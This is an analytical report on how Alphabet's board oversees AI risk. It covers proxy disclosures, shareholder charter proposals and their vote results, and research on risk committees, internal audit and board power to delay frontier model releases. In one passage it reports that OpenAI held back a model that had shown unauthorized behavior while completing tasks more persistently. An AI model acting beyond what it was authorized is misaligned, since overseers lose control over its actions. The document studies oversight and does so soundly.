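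In its reply to a 2026 proposal on AI-generated misinformation, the board wrote that Google manages AI risks under internal committees that include members of "Google's senior management and our Board". This could mean that independent directors review AI systems alongside managers, which would be important. It could also refer only to Pichai, who is both Google's chief executive and an Alphabet director. The board did not name the committees or the directors. If Pichai is the only director on them, the statement adds nothing to the case for independent oversight.

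### AI briefings in three years of proxy statements

The table compares what the board told shareholders from 2024 to 2026 about its AI briefings. The AI Principles mentioned in the table are Google's rules for responsible AI, first published in 2018.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair's letter | "Regular reports and updates" from the Audit and Compliance Committee and senior management keep the board involved in AI strategy and new issues | The board works "actively with management" on AI governance, including risk assessments; no mention of reports | The board is "actively engaged with management" in overseeing responsible AI development; no mention of reports |
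| Summary of board oversight | Full Board meetings cover AI "regularly and extensively"; senior managers report on it to the full Board and to the committee | No passage on AI briefings; a link to company reports on responsible AI and other subjects | No passage on AI briefings; a link to company reports |
| Reply to a proposal to put AI in a charter | Full Board meetings cover "AI issues"; the committee regularly receives reports from managers | No proposal with such a title | Full Board meetings cover "AI strategy"; committees report back; one committee covers AI risks "as needed" |
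| Who briefs directors on AI | Senior managers who work daily on the AI Principles, and the committee | "Management", in the chair's letter | Not stated; committees meet "key management personnel" |

The letters and summaries became less specific after 2024. That year, they described two ways that news about AI reached the directors, directly from senior managers and through a committee. By 2026, neither the letter nor the summary described how it reached them. The claim that AI is a regular subject at board meetings had moved to the board's reply to a shareholder proposal, which the board might not have written without the proposal.

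The board was shortening its proxy statement, which explains part of this change. It did not single AI out, since Alphabet also cut the 2024 summary's passages on sustainability, human rights, lobbying and other subjects from the 2025 summary. The cut still left shareholders with less information at a time when AI was becoming more important to the company.

The board's central claim has barely changed in two years. In 2024 it called AI "a long-standing topic that is regularly and extensively covered" at full Board meetings, and in 2026 it used almost the same words. The 2024 statement came four months after Google launched Gemini. By the 2026 statement, Google had released Gemini 3 and was adding agents to its products. The board may have changed its oversight a great deal in between, but the wording doesn't show whether it did. "Regularly" could describe anything from half an hour every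 quarter, or two hours a year, to an hour at each of the eight board meetings in 2025, or eight hours.

### AI strategy and AI risk

The two versions differ most in the subject the board says it covers. In 2024 this was AI, or "AI issues", and Alphabet added that reports and discussions kept the directors involved in anything that might affect the company's exposure to risk. In 2026 it was "AI strategy". The board wrote that regular discussions allow all the directors to oversee "business strategies and plans as they relate to AI", and it left out the statement about risk.

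Directors could easily spend a whole meeting on AI strategy, such as how many data centres to build, which products should use Gemini and whether Google is ahead of OpenAI, without discussing risk. A discussion of risk would cover how people could misuse a new model, how well its safeguards worked in tests and what result would lead Google to withhold it.

Strategy and risk overlap, and a board weighing a major launch would naturally ask about lawsuits or bad publicity. The board may have meant "strategy" to include such questions. Its heading for the passage refers to "AI strategy and risk" together, and it states separately that the full Board oversees AI risk effectively. The change of wording is therefore only weak evidence that directors now spend less time on risk. But the proposal was about oversight of risk, and the board's most definite statement in reply was that its meetings regularly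 cover strategy.

### What shareholders are not told

In its opposing statements on AI oversight, and in the chair's letters and oversight summaries of all three years, the board does not disclose:

- how many meetings had AI risk on the agenda, or how long the directors spent on it;
- which managers briefed them, and whether anyone from Google DeepMind did;
- whether directors saw the safety test results for any model, including Gemini 3;
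- which AI risks the committees passed on to the full Board; or
- what the directors decided, and whether they ever asked managers to change a plan.

The 2024 statement comes closest to addressing the second point. It mentions senior managers who work on the AI Principles every day but doesn't give their names or job titles.

The sponsors of the 2026 proposal believe that other companies are more explicit. They named Microsoft, eBay, Cisco and Comcast as companies that have assigned AI, or its risks, to at least one board committee, and called this "an increasingly common practice". Four examples chosen by advocates show that a large company can make such an assignment, but not how many do. The board did not respond to the comparison, although in the same reply it claimed to lead the industry in disclosure about AI, citing its annual reports on responsible AI and its technical documents on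 particular models. By the board's own description, these cover how the company manages AI risk and how its models perform in tests, rather than what directors do.

### The case for confidentiality

Boards have good reasons to keep their deliberations private. Directors ask better questions when they aren't afraid of looking ignorant or of having their words read out in court. Board papers often contain legal advice, and a company that publishes that advice could lose its right to withhold it from opponents in a lawsuit. Attackers might also use detailed safety results to find a model's weaknesses. Alphabet made a related argument in 2026 against a proposal on immigration policy, warning that publishing its plans for recruiting scarce AI talent would give competitors "a roadmap". It did not use this argument against the proposal on AI oversight, perhaps because amending a charter wouldn't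 reveal what directors say to one another.

These reasons support keeping private what directors say and much of what they see, but they are weaker reasons for not disclosing whether a review took place. Alphabet already publishes how many times each committee met and how many times it acted in writing, and this doesn't seem to have made directors less candid. Its proxy statement also includes a yearly Audit Committee report, in which SEC rules require the committee to state whether it has reviewed the audited accounts and discussed them with management. Shareholders learn that the review happened, while the discussion stays private.

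The board could publish a similar statement about AI. It might confirm that directors had reviewed the safety test results for each frontier model Google released during the year, and give the job title of the person who presented them. Such a statement could soon become boilerplate, as many audit committee reports have, and directors might hold a hurried review just so they could make it. But a false statement would carry legal risk, so a board that had not seen the results would have to ask for them or omit the statement.

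## The shareholders' case for writing AI into a charter

Shareholders have voted three times on proposals about the board's oversight of AI risk, in 2023, 2024 and 2026, and support fell each time. The first proposal was for an outside review of the committee that then handled most risks. The other two were for the board to add AI to a committee's charter.

| Year | Lead filer | Request | Votes for (millions) | Share of votes cast | Estimated share without Class B |
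|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Harrington Investments | An independent assessment of the Audit and Compliance Committee's oversight of risks to the public | 1,070 | 8.34% | At least 24% |
| 2024 | Trillium Asset Management | Make the Audit and Compliance Committee responsible for AI in its charter | 935 | 7.39% | At least 22% |
| 2025 | No such proposal | | | | |
| 2026 | Pension Plan of the United Church of Canada | Add AI, and its risks to human rights, to the Audit Committee's charter | 461 | 3.73% | 11.5% |

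The percentages count abstentions as votes against, as Alphabet does. The last column leaves out Class B stock, which carries ten votes a share, on the assumption that its holders all voted against. That column's figures for 2023 and 2024 also depend on there having been at least as much Class B stock then as in 2026, which is likely because holders can convert it into Class A.

### From an outside review to a written duty

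The Investor Alliance for Human Rights published the 2023 proposal under the title *Establish a Risk Oversight Committee*, but Harrington and its co-filers asked only for an independent assessment of the Audit and Compliance Committee, with a public report by September 2024. They thought the reviewers might recommend remedies such as a separate risk committee, director training, more frequent meetings and a way for employees to report problems anonymously. Most of their reasons concerned privacy and competition, including a $391.5 million settlement with 40 state attorneys general over location tracking. On AI, they complained that Google had forced out researchers who found racial bias in its systems. Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023) records the proposal's defeat.

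The board's reply in the 2023 proxy statement helped later filers. It listed AI among the risks for which "primary responsibility" lay with the Audit and Compliance Committee, which could raise issues with the full Board (Alphabet, 2023). The following year, shareholders asked the board to add AI to that committee's charter, which would formalize an assignment the board had already described.

Trillium Asset Management, an American investment manager, filed the 2024 version with Mercy Investment Services. They wanted the committee to oversee Alphabet's AI activities and ensure that managers fully carried out the company's AI Principles. Trillium argued in its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2024), a letter urging other shareholders to vote in favor, that Google was rushing products out. It cited a Bloomberg report, based on accounts from 18 current and former workers, that Google had given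 less priority to its ethical commitments to keep up with competitors. It also cited that year's failure of Gemini's image generator, which Sundar Pichai had called "completely unacceptable". The proposal won 7.39% of the vote, based on the totals Alphabet reported in its *Form 8-K* (2024).

The drawback of tying the committee's duty to the AI Principles was that Google can change them. In February 2025 it dropped its pledges not to pursue certain harmful technologies, including weapons and surveillance tools, as Zevin Asset Management's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-6(g)* (2026) recounts. Under Trillium's wording, the committee would still have checked that managers followed the Principles, but the Principles would have prohibited less.

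No one revived the charter request in 2025. Instead, the United Church of Canada's pension plan led a proposal for an independent assessment of how Google's AI-driven targeted advertising affects human rights. The Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE), a Canadian group that works with institutional investors, backed the proposal. SHARE (2025) noted that a similar proposal had won more than 48% of independent shareholders' votes a year earlier. IPE's *Danish pension fund CIO takes floor at Alphabet AGM* reported that shareholders rejected the 2025 proposal.

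In October 2025 the board removed human rights from the committee charters, and the pension plan then sought to change the charters. SHARE filed the plan's Proposal 12 jointly with Parnassus Investments and the Danish fund PFA Pension for the 2026 meeting. It requested "formal oversight" of responsible AI development and of AI risks to the human rights of users and others. Under the proposal, the Audit Committee would review Alphabet's AI policies, how well managers carried them out, and the risks from new regulation, and would discuss anything significant with the full board.

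The filers' evidence of harm was uneven. They cited the settlement that created the Risk and Compliance Committee as an example of the cost of weak AI governance, but that lawsuit was about antitrust. SHARE (2026) offered better examples in a press release before the vote, including a $68 million settlement of claims that Google Assistant had recorded private conversations without consent. Alphabet and the chatbot company Character.AI had also settled lawsuits alleging that chatbots harmed minors. These cases show that AI products already create legal costs for Alphabet, but not that directors were unaware of the problems or that a different charter would have prevented them.

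### What a written duty could do

The best argument for naming AI in the charter is that somebody would then have to ask about it even when nothing has gone wrong. The Risk and Compliance Committee helps with AI risk "as needed", so it can leave the subject off its agenda in a quiet year. If the charter listed AI, managers would expect to report on it, and a director who had heard nothing for six months would have a reason to complain. Marian Macindoe of Parnassus believes a written duty would help ensure Alphabet is "systematically monitoring" AI risks.

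A charter duty would also give managers a committee to report AI problems to. Zevin, which was campaigning for a separate proposal on data and government customers, complained that Alphabet doesn't disclose how risky contracts reach the board for review, or what triggers a review. Proposal 12 would have addressed part of this complaint by naming the committee that should hear about AI problems and decide which ones the full board needed to discuss, but it would not have specified when managers should report them.

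The second benefit is accountability. Trillium argued that a written responsibility would give shareholders a basis for holding directors to account through "proxy votes, engagement, and litigation". Something like this already happens in other areas. Glass Lewis (2025), which advises institutional investors on how to vote, recommended voting against John Hennessy, citing Alphabet's unequal share classes and its disclosures about diversity. It probably held Hennessy responsible because he chairs the committee that oversees corporate governance. At the 2026 meeting, he received the lowest support of any director, 85%, or an estimated 54% without Class B shares.

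There is no obvious equivalent for AI. Roger Ferguson, who chairs both the Audit Committee and the Risk and Compliance Committee, won 98.5% of the vote in 2026, or about 95% excluding Class B shares. Some of the people who voted for him must have had doubts about Alphabet's handling of AI, since proposals for reports on it won far more than 5% of the votes outside Class B. They may have voted for him because they think he is doing a good job. But if they wanted to blame a director for neglecting AI, they would find no charter that assigns it to a committee he chairs.

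Hennessy's case also shows the limits of this kind of accountability. He kept his seat, and by that estimate would have kept it without the founders' votes. Alphabet also kept its share classes, because the founders opposed changing them and outvoted everyone else. A protest vote can embarrass a director and show the rest of the board that investors are unhappy. That may be enough to change a committee's agenda, but it is unlikely to stop the release of a model.

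Trillium suspected that the board opposed its proposal because it wanted to limit the directors' own liability. Trillium had no direct evidence of this, and the board has never given it as a reason. The suspicion is plausible because a written duty would give plaintiffs a specific obligation they could accuse directors of neglecting. The duty would benefit shareholders only if directors took it seriously, and fear of a lawsuit is one reason they might.

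The filers also appealed to consistency. In 2024 Trillium pointed out that the Audit and Compliance Committee's charter already covered data privacy, security, and civil and human rights, and argued that AI mattered at least as much. This argument no longer worked in 2026 because the new charters had dropped all of these topics. SHARE could make a stronger complaint, that the board had put human rights in writing and then removed it without explaining why. According to SHARE, this happened as Accenture, Meta and other companies were assigning AI oversight to board committees.

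The October 2025 revision also revealed a weakness in the request. The board can rewrite a charter without asking shareholders, so a duty to oversee AI would last only as long as the directors wanted it to. But investors can see when a duty is deleted from a charter. They knew the reference to human rights had been removed because they could compare the old charter with the new ones. They can't tell whether the committee's regular reports on AI, which no charter required, stopped at the same time.

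A committee could also satisfy the wording of Proposal 12 with a single presentation a year. The filers did not ask the committee to publish anything about its work, hire an AI expert or see test results before a model's release. Their proposal would have made clear who was responsible for AI risk, but shareholders would still have had to take the quality of the oversight on trust.

### The 2026 vote without the founders

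Proposal 12 received 461 million votes in favor and 11,863 million against, with about 46 million abstentions. Alphabet reported these totals in its Form 8-K of 11 June 2026, and a data vendor compiled them in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). The 3.73% figure comes from these totals, and Glass Lewis independently gives 3.7%. The vendor puts support for the report on AI data usage at 12.21% and support for the report on AI misinformation at 9.26%.

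Most of the opposition came from Class B stock. Alphabet doesn't publish results by share class, but its proxy statement gives the number of shares on 6 April 2026, the date that determined who could vote, which is enough for an estimate:

1. There were 835,779,041 Class B shares with ten votes each, or about 8,358 million votes. The 5,823,665,113 Class A shares had one vote each.
2. Shareholders cast 12,370 million votes on Proposal 12, including abstentions.
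3. If every Class B vote was cast and went against the proposal, Class A holders cast the remaining 4,013 million.
4. The 461 million votes in favor were therefore 11.5% of the Class A votes cast.

The assumption in the third step is sound for the founders. Larry Page and Sergey Brin control about 7,470 million votes between them, and each has more than 3,500 million. Only about 1,800 million Alphabet votes were missing from the count, so neither founder can have left all his votes uncast. The proposal won only 461 million votes, so neither can have cast all his votes for it. Unless they split their votes in some strange way, both opposed it.

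The votes of other Class B holders are less certain. Alphabet's directors and executive officers own 92.2% of the class. If the holders of the other 7.8% didn't vote, more of the votes cast must have come from Class A, and support among those Class A votes falls to 9.9%. Support was 7.9% of all Class A shares, including those that weren't voted. A simpler estimate, which assumes everybody voted, gives about 9%. None of these methods puts support among outside investors much above one vote in nine.

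The founders' control therefore can't explain why Proposal 12 did so badly. It would have failed by a wide margin if every share had carried one vote. The vendor's estimates for other proposals on the same ballot, made in the same way, show that outside shareholders were quite willing to vote against the board's advice:

| 2026 proposal | Share of votes cast | Estimated share without Class B |
|---|---|---|
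| Equal voting rights for all shares | 31.10% | 95.9% |
| Report on AI data usage | 12.21% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI misinformation | 9.26% | 28.6% |
| Report on data privacy governance | 6.01% | 18.5% |
| AI oversight in the Audit Committee's charter | 3.73% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use and AI | 1.50% | 4.6% |

More than a third of outside shareholders' votes supported a proposal for a report on the data Google uses to train and run its AI. Many investors evidently want to know more about Alphabet's AI risks, but few thought this amendment was the way to deal with them.

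Support among outsiders has also roughly halved since 2024, when it was at least 22% by the same method. SHARE's figure for the advertising proposal implies a starting point of about 19%, but the decline is still large. Much of the decline has little to do with charters. According to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026.

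### What advisers and large investors made of it

Glass Lewis thinks investors expect more from directors on AI than they used to, but are reluctant to override a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and offers a sensible solution. It also suggested that some investors worried about overloading audit committees. These are reasonable guesses by a firm that talks to many large shareholders, but it offered no survey of how they decided. Its explanations came after the vote and don't include its own recommendation to clients.

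Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the other leading voting adviser, has set out a standard that helps the board. As Trillium relayed it in 2024, ISS saw three acceptable forms of AI oversight:

- the full board or a committee is responsible for AI, or the company lists AI among the topics they considered during the year;
- at least one director has expertise in AI; or
- the company has an AI ethics board or a similar body.

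Trillium maintained that Alphabet met none of these tests and that the board's reply offered only "unsupported assertions" on them. But a board appears to meet the first test if its proxy statement says that all its directors oversee AI, whatever the charters contain. An investor who followed that standard could decide that Proposal 12 was unnecessary, even if they wanted better evidence that the oversight was real.

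Neither firm appears to have published its recommendation on Proposal 12. Many institutions follow their advice, so an endorsement from either would probably have brought in more votes. The result therefore suggests, but does not confirm, that both firms opposed it.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, run by Norges Bank Investment Management, is one of the few large investors to have taken a public position on a related question. Shortly before the meeting, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the fund supported a proposal on governments' use of Google's AI and cloud technology. This was apparently the data privacy proposal that Zevin was promoting, which asked for a report. Proposal 12 asked for a different remedy, so the fund's support for the data privacy proposal doesn't show how it voted on Proposal 12.

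Most of the big index funds must have voted against Proposal 12 or abstained. BlackRock, the largest outside shareholder that Alphabet discloses, held about 355 million votes, or 2.5% of the total. That is more than three-quarters of the 461 million votes cast in favor, so if BlackRock and a second holder of that size had both supported the proposal, it would have received well over 461 million.

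The investors who publicly supported the earlier versions were mostly smaller. Six firms declared in a database run by PRI, a network of institutional investors, that they would vote for the 2024 proposal. EdenTree, a British fund manager, said the proposal would "codify" oversight the committee already carried out. Whitley Asset Management thought writing the duty down could clarify who was accountable. Five investors declared support in the database's 2023 entry, PRI's *Performance Review of Audit and Compliance Committee at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, and the Italian manager Anima explained that an independent assessment would give shareholders more information. The 2026 entry, PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, listed no declarations in May, a few weeks before the vote. Investors choose whether to declare, so these lists are a poor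 guide to investors' opinion in general, but they show what supporters hoped to gain.

EdenTree's reason fit the 2024 proposal better than the 2026 one. In 2024 the amendment would have confirmed existing practice, but by 2026 the Audit Committee had given up its compliance work. An investor who liked the 2024 proposal because it changed little might have seen the 2026 version as a reorganization.

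### Why reports did better than a charter change

The obvious flaw in Proposal 12 was that it named the Audit Committee, although the board had already created the Risk and Compliance Committee. The filers knew about the new committee, because they mentioned its charter in their supporting statement. They probably chose the Audit Committee because its charter had covered human rights since 2020. But an investor who agreed that AI belonged in a charter could still vote against adding it to the Audit Committee's.

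The choice looked worse because the Audit Committee's workload had grown, from nine meetings in 2022 to 13 in 2025. But the same three directors sit on both committees, so the practical difference would have been small, and the board could have met the spirit of the request by amending the newer charter instead.

The voting record suggests that Proposal 12 lost few votes by naming the wrong committee. In 2024 no risk committee existed, and the Audit and Compliance Committee was the natural place for AI. Yet the charter proposal that year won only 42% as many votes as a proposal for a report on AI misinformation. In 2026 the corresponding figure was 40%. If naming the wrong committee had lost many votes, the gap should have widened much more. The gap was similar in 2023, when the request to review the committee won about half as many votes as one for disclosures about Google's algorithms.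 Three meetings are not many, and the proposals differed in other ways, but shareholders seem to have preferred disclosure at all three.

The human rights language is not an obvious explanation either. In 2024, the proposal for a human rights assessment of targeted advertising won 18.5% of the vote, more than any other AI proposal that year.

A likelier explanation is that a report requires less of the board. The company has to gather and publish some facts, but directors can still run their meetings as they like. A charter amendment sets how directors divide their work, which they usually understand better than shareholders do. Shareholders don't always prefer reports, since the proposal for one on water use and AI did worse than Proposal 12. Nearly all outside investors voted for equal voting rights, which would change far more than a charter, so they aren't always reluctant to interfere.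 They could see exactly what was wrong with the share structure and how the proposal would fix it.

The sponsors of Proposal 12 could not offer such a clear case. They could show that the words "human rights" had disappeared from the charters, but not that directors had missed a warning about AI as a result. To prove that, they would need to know what the directors had seen and discussed, which the board keeps confidential. They might therefore have done better to start by requesting a report on how the board reviews AI risk. They would not have had to choose a committee, and a poor report would have given investors a reason to demand a charter change later.

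The low vote may also make it harder to submit the same request again. According to the vendor, SEC rules set a 5% threshold for resubmitting a proposal after its first year, and Proposal 12 fell short. Alphabet could probably keep a close copy off the 2027 ballot, although it has seldom tried to exclude proposals. Glass Lewis counted one exclusion notice from the company in each of the past two years.

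## The case for a board committee with power over frontier models

Proposal 12 would have given Alphabet's directors a written duty to oversee AI, but no new source of information about Google DeepMind and no power over model releases. Researchers who study how AI companies govern themselves usually go further and recommend a board risk committee, a chief risk officer, and internal auditors who report to directors rather than managers. They borrow these ideas from banking and other high-risk industries. The strongest version of this approach also lets directors delay a model's release.

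### What the research recommends

Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, has done much of the work applying these ideas to AI. His *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) starts from the problem that it's often unclear who in an AI company is responsible for managing risk. It recommends a model, popular in finance, that divides the work among people who build products, people who monitor and challenge them, and auditors who check both.

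*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) calls for a permanent team, independent of senior management, that tells the board whether the company's risk management works. Schuett argued that such a team would give directors a source of information other than the executives, who may tell directors what they want to hear. At the time, he could find no public sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit team, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet have since created board committees for safety or risk.

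*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey from April and May 2023 in which experts broadly supported these structures. Of the 92 people invited, 51 responded, about half from AI developers and the rest from academia and civil society. They rated 50 practices on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", though some questions were optional.

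| Practice | Responses | Agreed | Disagreed | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits of models | 51 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Pausing development if a model shows dangerous capabilities | 51 | 92.2% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Internal audit team that reports to the board | 51 | 86.3% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Board risk committee | 37 | 81.1% | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Chief risk officer | 38 | 78.9% | 2.6% | 10.5% |
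| Average of all 50 practices | | 85.2% | 4.6% | |

Few people objected to the three corporate structures, but support for two of them was below the survey's average. Respondents were more enthusiastic about testing models than about reorganizing boards. The survey's designers acknowledged that they chose the experts themselves, described the practices in general terms that were easy to agree with, and didn't ask for reasons. None of the 50 practices was a board veto over releases, so the survey isn't evidence that experts support that part of the case.

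More recent work has moved from whether developers need internal auditors to what the auditors would do. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compared audits at three levels:

- A model audit checks whether tests for dangerous capabilities are sound and whether safeguards work. It gives the most direct evidence, but it needs scarce specialists, can hold up a release, and goes out of date quickly.
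- A system audit covers the surrounding defences, such as monitoring, access controls and protection against theft of the model.
- A governance audit asks who can approve a release, who hears about problems and who can override a warning. It is the cheapest of the three and interferes least with development.

A governance audit would be a sensible place for Alphabet to start. It would show directors whether a bad test result has to reach them, which no committee charter specifies, and the auditors wouldn't need to be experts on Gemini.

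### From a test result to a delayed release

Put together, the proposals would work like this:

1. **Developers test the model.** The teams that build a model are responsible for its risks in the first instance. But Schuett notes that the people who evaluate a model during training are often the people developing it. They want to finish it, so they may play down a worrying result without meaning to.
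2. **A risk team challenges them.** The chief risk officer's staff ask whether the developers looked for the right dangers and whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief risk officer then tells the directors how serious the remaining risk is.
3. **Internal auditors check both groups.** They attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company followed its own rules. Their head reports directly to a board committee, and tells it how far to trust the chief risk officer's report.
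4. **Directors decide whether to intervene.** If the evidence isn't good enough, the committee can delay the release until managers have improved it.

Suppose Google's testers conclude that a new Gemini model couldn't carry out a serious cyberattack, and the chief risk officer reports that the risk is low. The auditors then find that the testers spent only two days trying to get the model to attack a network, although the company's rules required two weeks. The auditors don't know whether the model is dangerous, but they can tell the directors that the testers and the risk officer don't know either. The committee could then delay the release until the required testing is finished, without having to judge for itself whether the model is dangerous.

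Without the fourth step, directors would have to persuade the chief executive to wait or threaten to replace him. Firing Sundar Pichai over two weeks of missing tests would be so extreme that nobody involved would believe the threat. A power to delay gives directors a response in proportion to the problem.

Alphabet already has some of these pieces, including a Risk and Compliance Committee that can conduct investigations and hire experts. It very probably has internal auditors too, since Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as standard at listed companies. The important questions are whether the auditors examine the safety of frontier models and whether directors could act on their findings before a launch.

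Timing would be a practical difficulty. Gomez and colleagues cite 2024 figures of about 110 days between major model releases. If the committee met four times a year, a model that was ready just after one meeting might wait about 91 days for the next. Directors would need to meet at short notice or agree in advance which test results would require a special meeting.

### How other developers compare

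OpenAI comes closest to the researchers' model. In September 2024 it announced an independent Safety and Security Committee of its board, replacing an earlier committee that included its chief executive, Sam Altman. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* reported that the new committee would oversee safety evaluations for major releases and could delay a launch until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns. Its first chair was Zico Kolter, who headed the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

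For the other developers, the best comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The study, from the AI risk organization SaferAI, scored 12 companies' published safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will manage severe risks from their models.

| Company | Board body responsible | Does its charter name AI? | Can it block a release? |
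|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Full Board, with committees helping | No | No charter gives a committee this power; the full Board can overrule executives |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Unconfirmed, though the committee exists to oversee AI safety | Yes, on paper; the full board can also reverse decisions |
| Anthropic | Full board; no dedicated risk committee in its framework | Unconfirmed | The framework gave approval to executives and reports to the board |
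| Microsoft | At least one committee, according to Alphabet shareholders | Unconfirmed | No clear power in its framework |
| Meta | Possibly its "risk and strategy committee" | Unconfirmed; SHARE says a committee oversees AI | No clear power in its framework |
| xAI | None clearly identified in its framework | Unconfirmed | No clear power in its framework |

The charter column is the weakest part of this comparison. The claims about Microsoft and Meta come from investors who were campaigning for a change at Alphabet and had an interest in making Alphabet look behind. Kohler reported that Meta chartered its risk and strategy committee in 2025, but not that the committee oversees AI. The last column depends mostly on safety frameworks, which companies can rewrite. Anthropic rewrote its framework while Stelling and colleagues were finishing their study, and removed its commitment to pause even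 if competitors didn't.

Still, Alphabet's board could reasonably argue that most of its competitors do no better. In the study, nine of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for oversight by a board risk committee. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90%, and Anthropic scored 25%. Alphabet would have more trouble arguing that a committee with power over releases is impractical, since OpenAI, one of its main competitors, set one up two years ago.

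Anthropic, by contrast, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board that can elect and remove some of the directors. Under the framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, the trust received the evidence behind a decision to release a model before the release. The framework also gave an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer the job of approving the training and release of certain models. This role was the closest to a chief risk officer at any of the 12 companies, though it was unclear whether the officer was supposed to make the decisions or challenge them.

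### Independent ratings of Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind scored 12% for risk governance in the SaferAI study. The median among the 12 companies was 20%, and only two scored lower than DeepMind. The scores were based on whether a company had clear decision-makers, people who could challenge them, audits, board oversight, a culture in which staff could speak up, and openness about all of this.

DeepMind did reasonably well on some details, scoring at least 50% for explaining how it decides whether to go ahead with a model and 50% for tracking risks. But it scored 0% on whether it has an executive risk officer and 10% for internal audit. It also scored 10% for describing its governance, because its framework referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them.

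These scores are based on the published framework, and DeepMind's actual practices may be better. We can also learn little from them about Alphabet's committees, which have their own charters. But the framework should make clear whether those committees have a role in decisions about frontier models, and its phrase "appropriate corporate governance bodies" could mean Alphabet's board, a group of executives or both.

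A later rating is more favorable. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, gave Google DeepMind a C overall, or 2.01 on a scale where an A is worth 4. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence gathered up to 3 June.

| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks |
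|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| xAI | F | F | D |

The C- for governance is less relevant to Alphabet's board than it looks, because three of the four indicators behind it cover whistleblowing and the other covers the company's structure and mandate. The index assesses risk governance separately, as one of four indicators in the safety frameworks grade. Both grades mix the board's role with other things, and each expert could decide how to weight the indicators.

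The index's written advice is more useful. It recommends that Google DeepMind establish clear authority over decisions, an executive risk officer and independent audit, which is close to what Schuett proposed. It also finds it unclear "which internal body can halt deployment independently of executive leadership". DeepMind answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, so it had a chance to clarify this. The institute advocates stricter safety measures, but SaferAI found much the same gap using different criteria.

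### Whether board power has changed a decision

OpenAI provided a test case in September 2026, when it paused training of its most advanced models and then held back a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns that led to the delay. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that gain against unauthorized behavior, and the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

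Beaumont did not mention the Safety and Security Committee in connection with either the pause or the delay, so the committee has no documented role in either decision. On the available evidence, employees and executives deserve the credit, although a short news story could easily omit the committee's involvement, and OpenAI may well have consulted it privately.

The committee's power could be useful even if the committee did nothing in this case. OpenAI's executives evidently agreed that the model wasn't ready, so nobody had to overrule them. A board's power to delay a release matters most when executives want to go ahead despite evidence that they shouldn't. The committee has no documented case of that kind, perhaps because the disagreement never arose, the directors gave way, or they settled it in private.

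OpenAI's directors overruled management once, in November 2023, when they fired Altman. Some of them reportedly believed he had withheld important information and lied to them. After protests inside and outside the company, several directors had to resign and Altman returned. Schuett treats the episode as a warning about directors who can't rely on what executives tell them, but cautions that many of the facts aren't public. The episode also suggests that a board's legal power may have little effect if staff side with the chief executive, though delaying one model would probably provoke less resistance than firing a popular boss.

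The record outside AI is mixed. Kohler points out that Silicon Valley Bank had a board risk committee and still collapsed. But she also recalls a committee at her former company that understood a coming wave of enforcement sooner than management did and helped set priorities for the response. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to better fraud prevention and stronger internal controls. These links don't prove that auditors caused the improvement, since a well-run company is also more likely to hire good auditors. He found no study of internal audit at a frontier AI developer.

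### What sceptics say

The most serious objection is that a committee can only act on what managers tell it. The directors might have the power to stop a dangerous model but never learn that it was dangerous. Internal audit is supposed to solve this problem, but Schuett accepts that senior managers can find informal ways to influence the auditors. He also doubts that many people know both auditing and AI. An auditor who doesn't understand a safety test may only be able to confirm that somebody ran it.

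One reply is to give directors several sources of information that managers would struggle to control all at once. Internal auditors could take confidential reports from employees, such as an engineer who believes a model is unsafe when a superior wants to release it anyway. Outside reviewers could also check the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) explores reviews of whether a developer is following its own published rules, because outsiders often can't tell. These reviewers would depend less on Google for their careers, though they would still need Google to give them access. Bad news might still not reach directors, but a manager who wanted to hide it would have to mislead more people.

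A specialist committee might also let the other directors treat AI as someone else's job. But the committee could do the detailed review while the full Board kept the final decision, as at OpenAI, where the board can reverse executives' decisions. Alphabet's directors would then have to discuss the committee's findings before overruling it.

A power to delay could also be expensive, because Gemini competes with models from several well-funded companies and a few weeks can matter. Schuett expects that internal auditors would sometimes find flaws in a developer's tests and add weeks or months to a release. He replies that rushing can cost more. In 2023 Alphabet's share price fell 9%, a loss of about $100 billion in market value, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. His example is limited, because a committee looking for catastrophic risks might not have caught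 an ordinary factual error. But it shows that a hasty launch can hurt shareholders, so directors who delayed one wouldn't necessarily be putting safety ahead of the company's interests.

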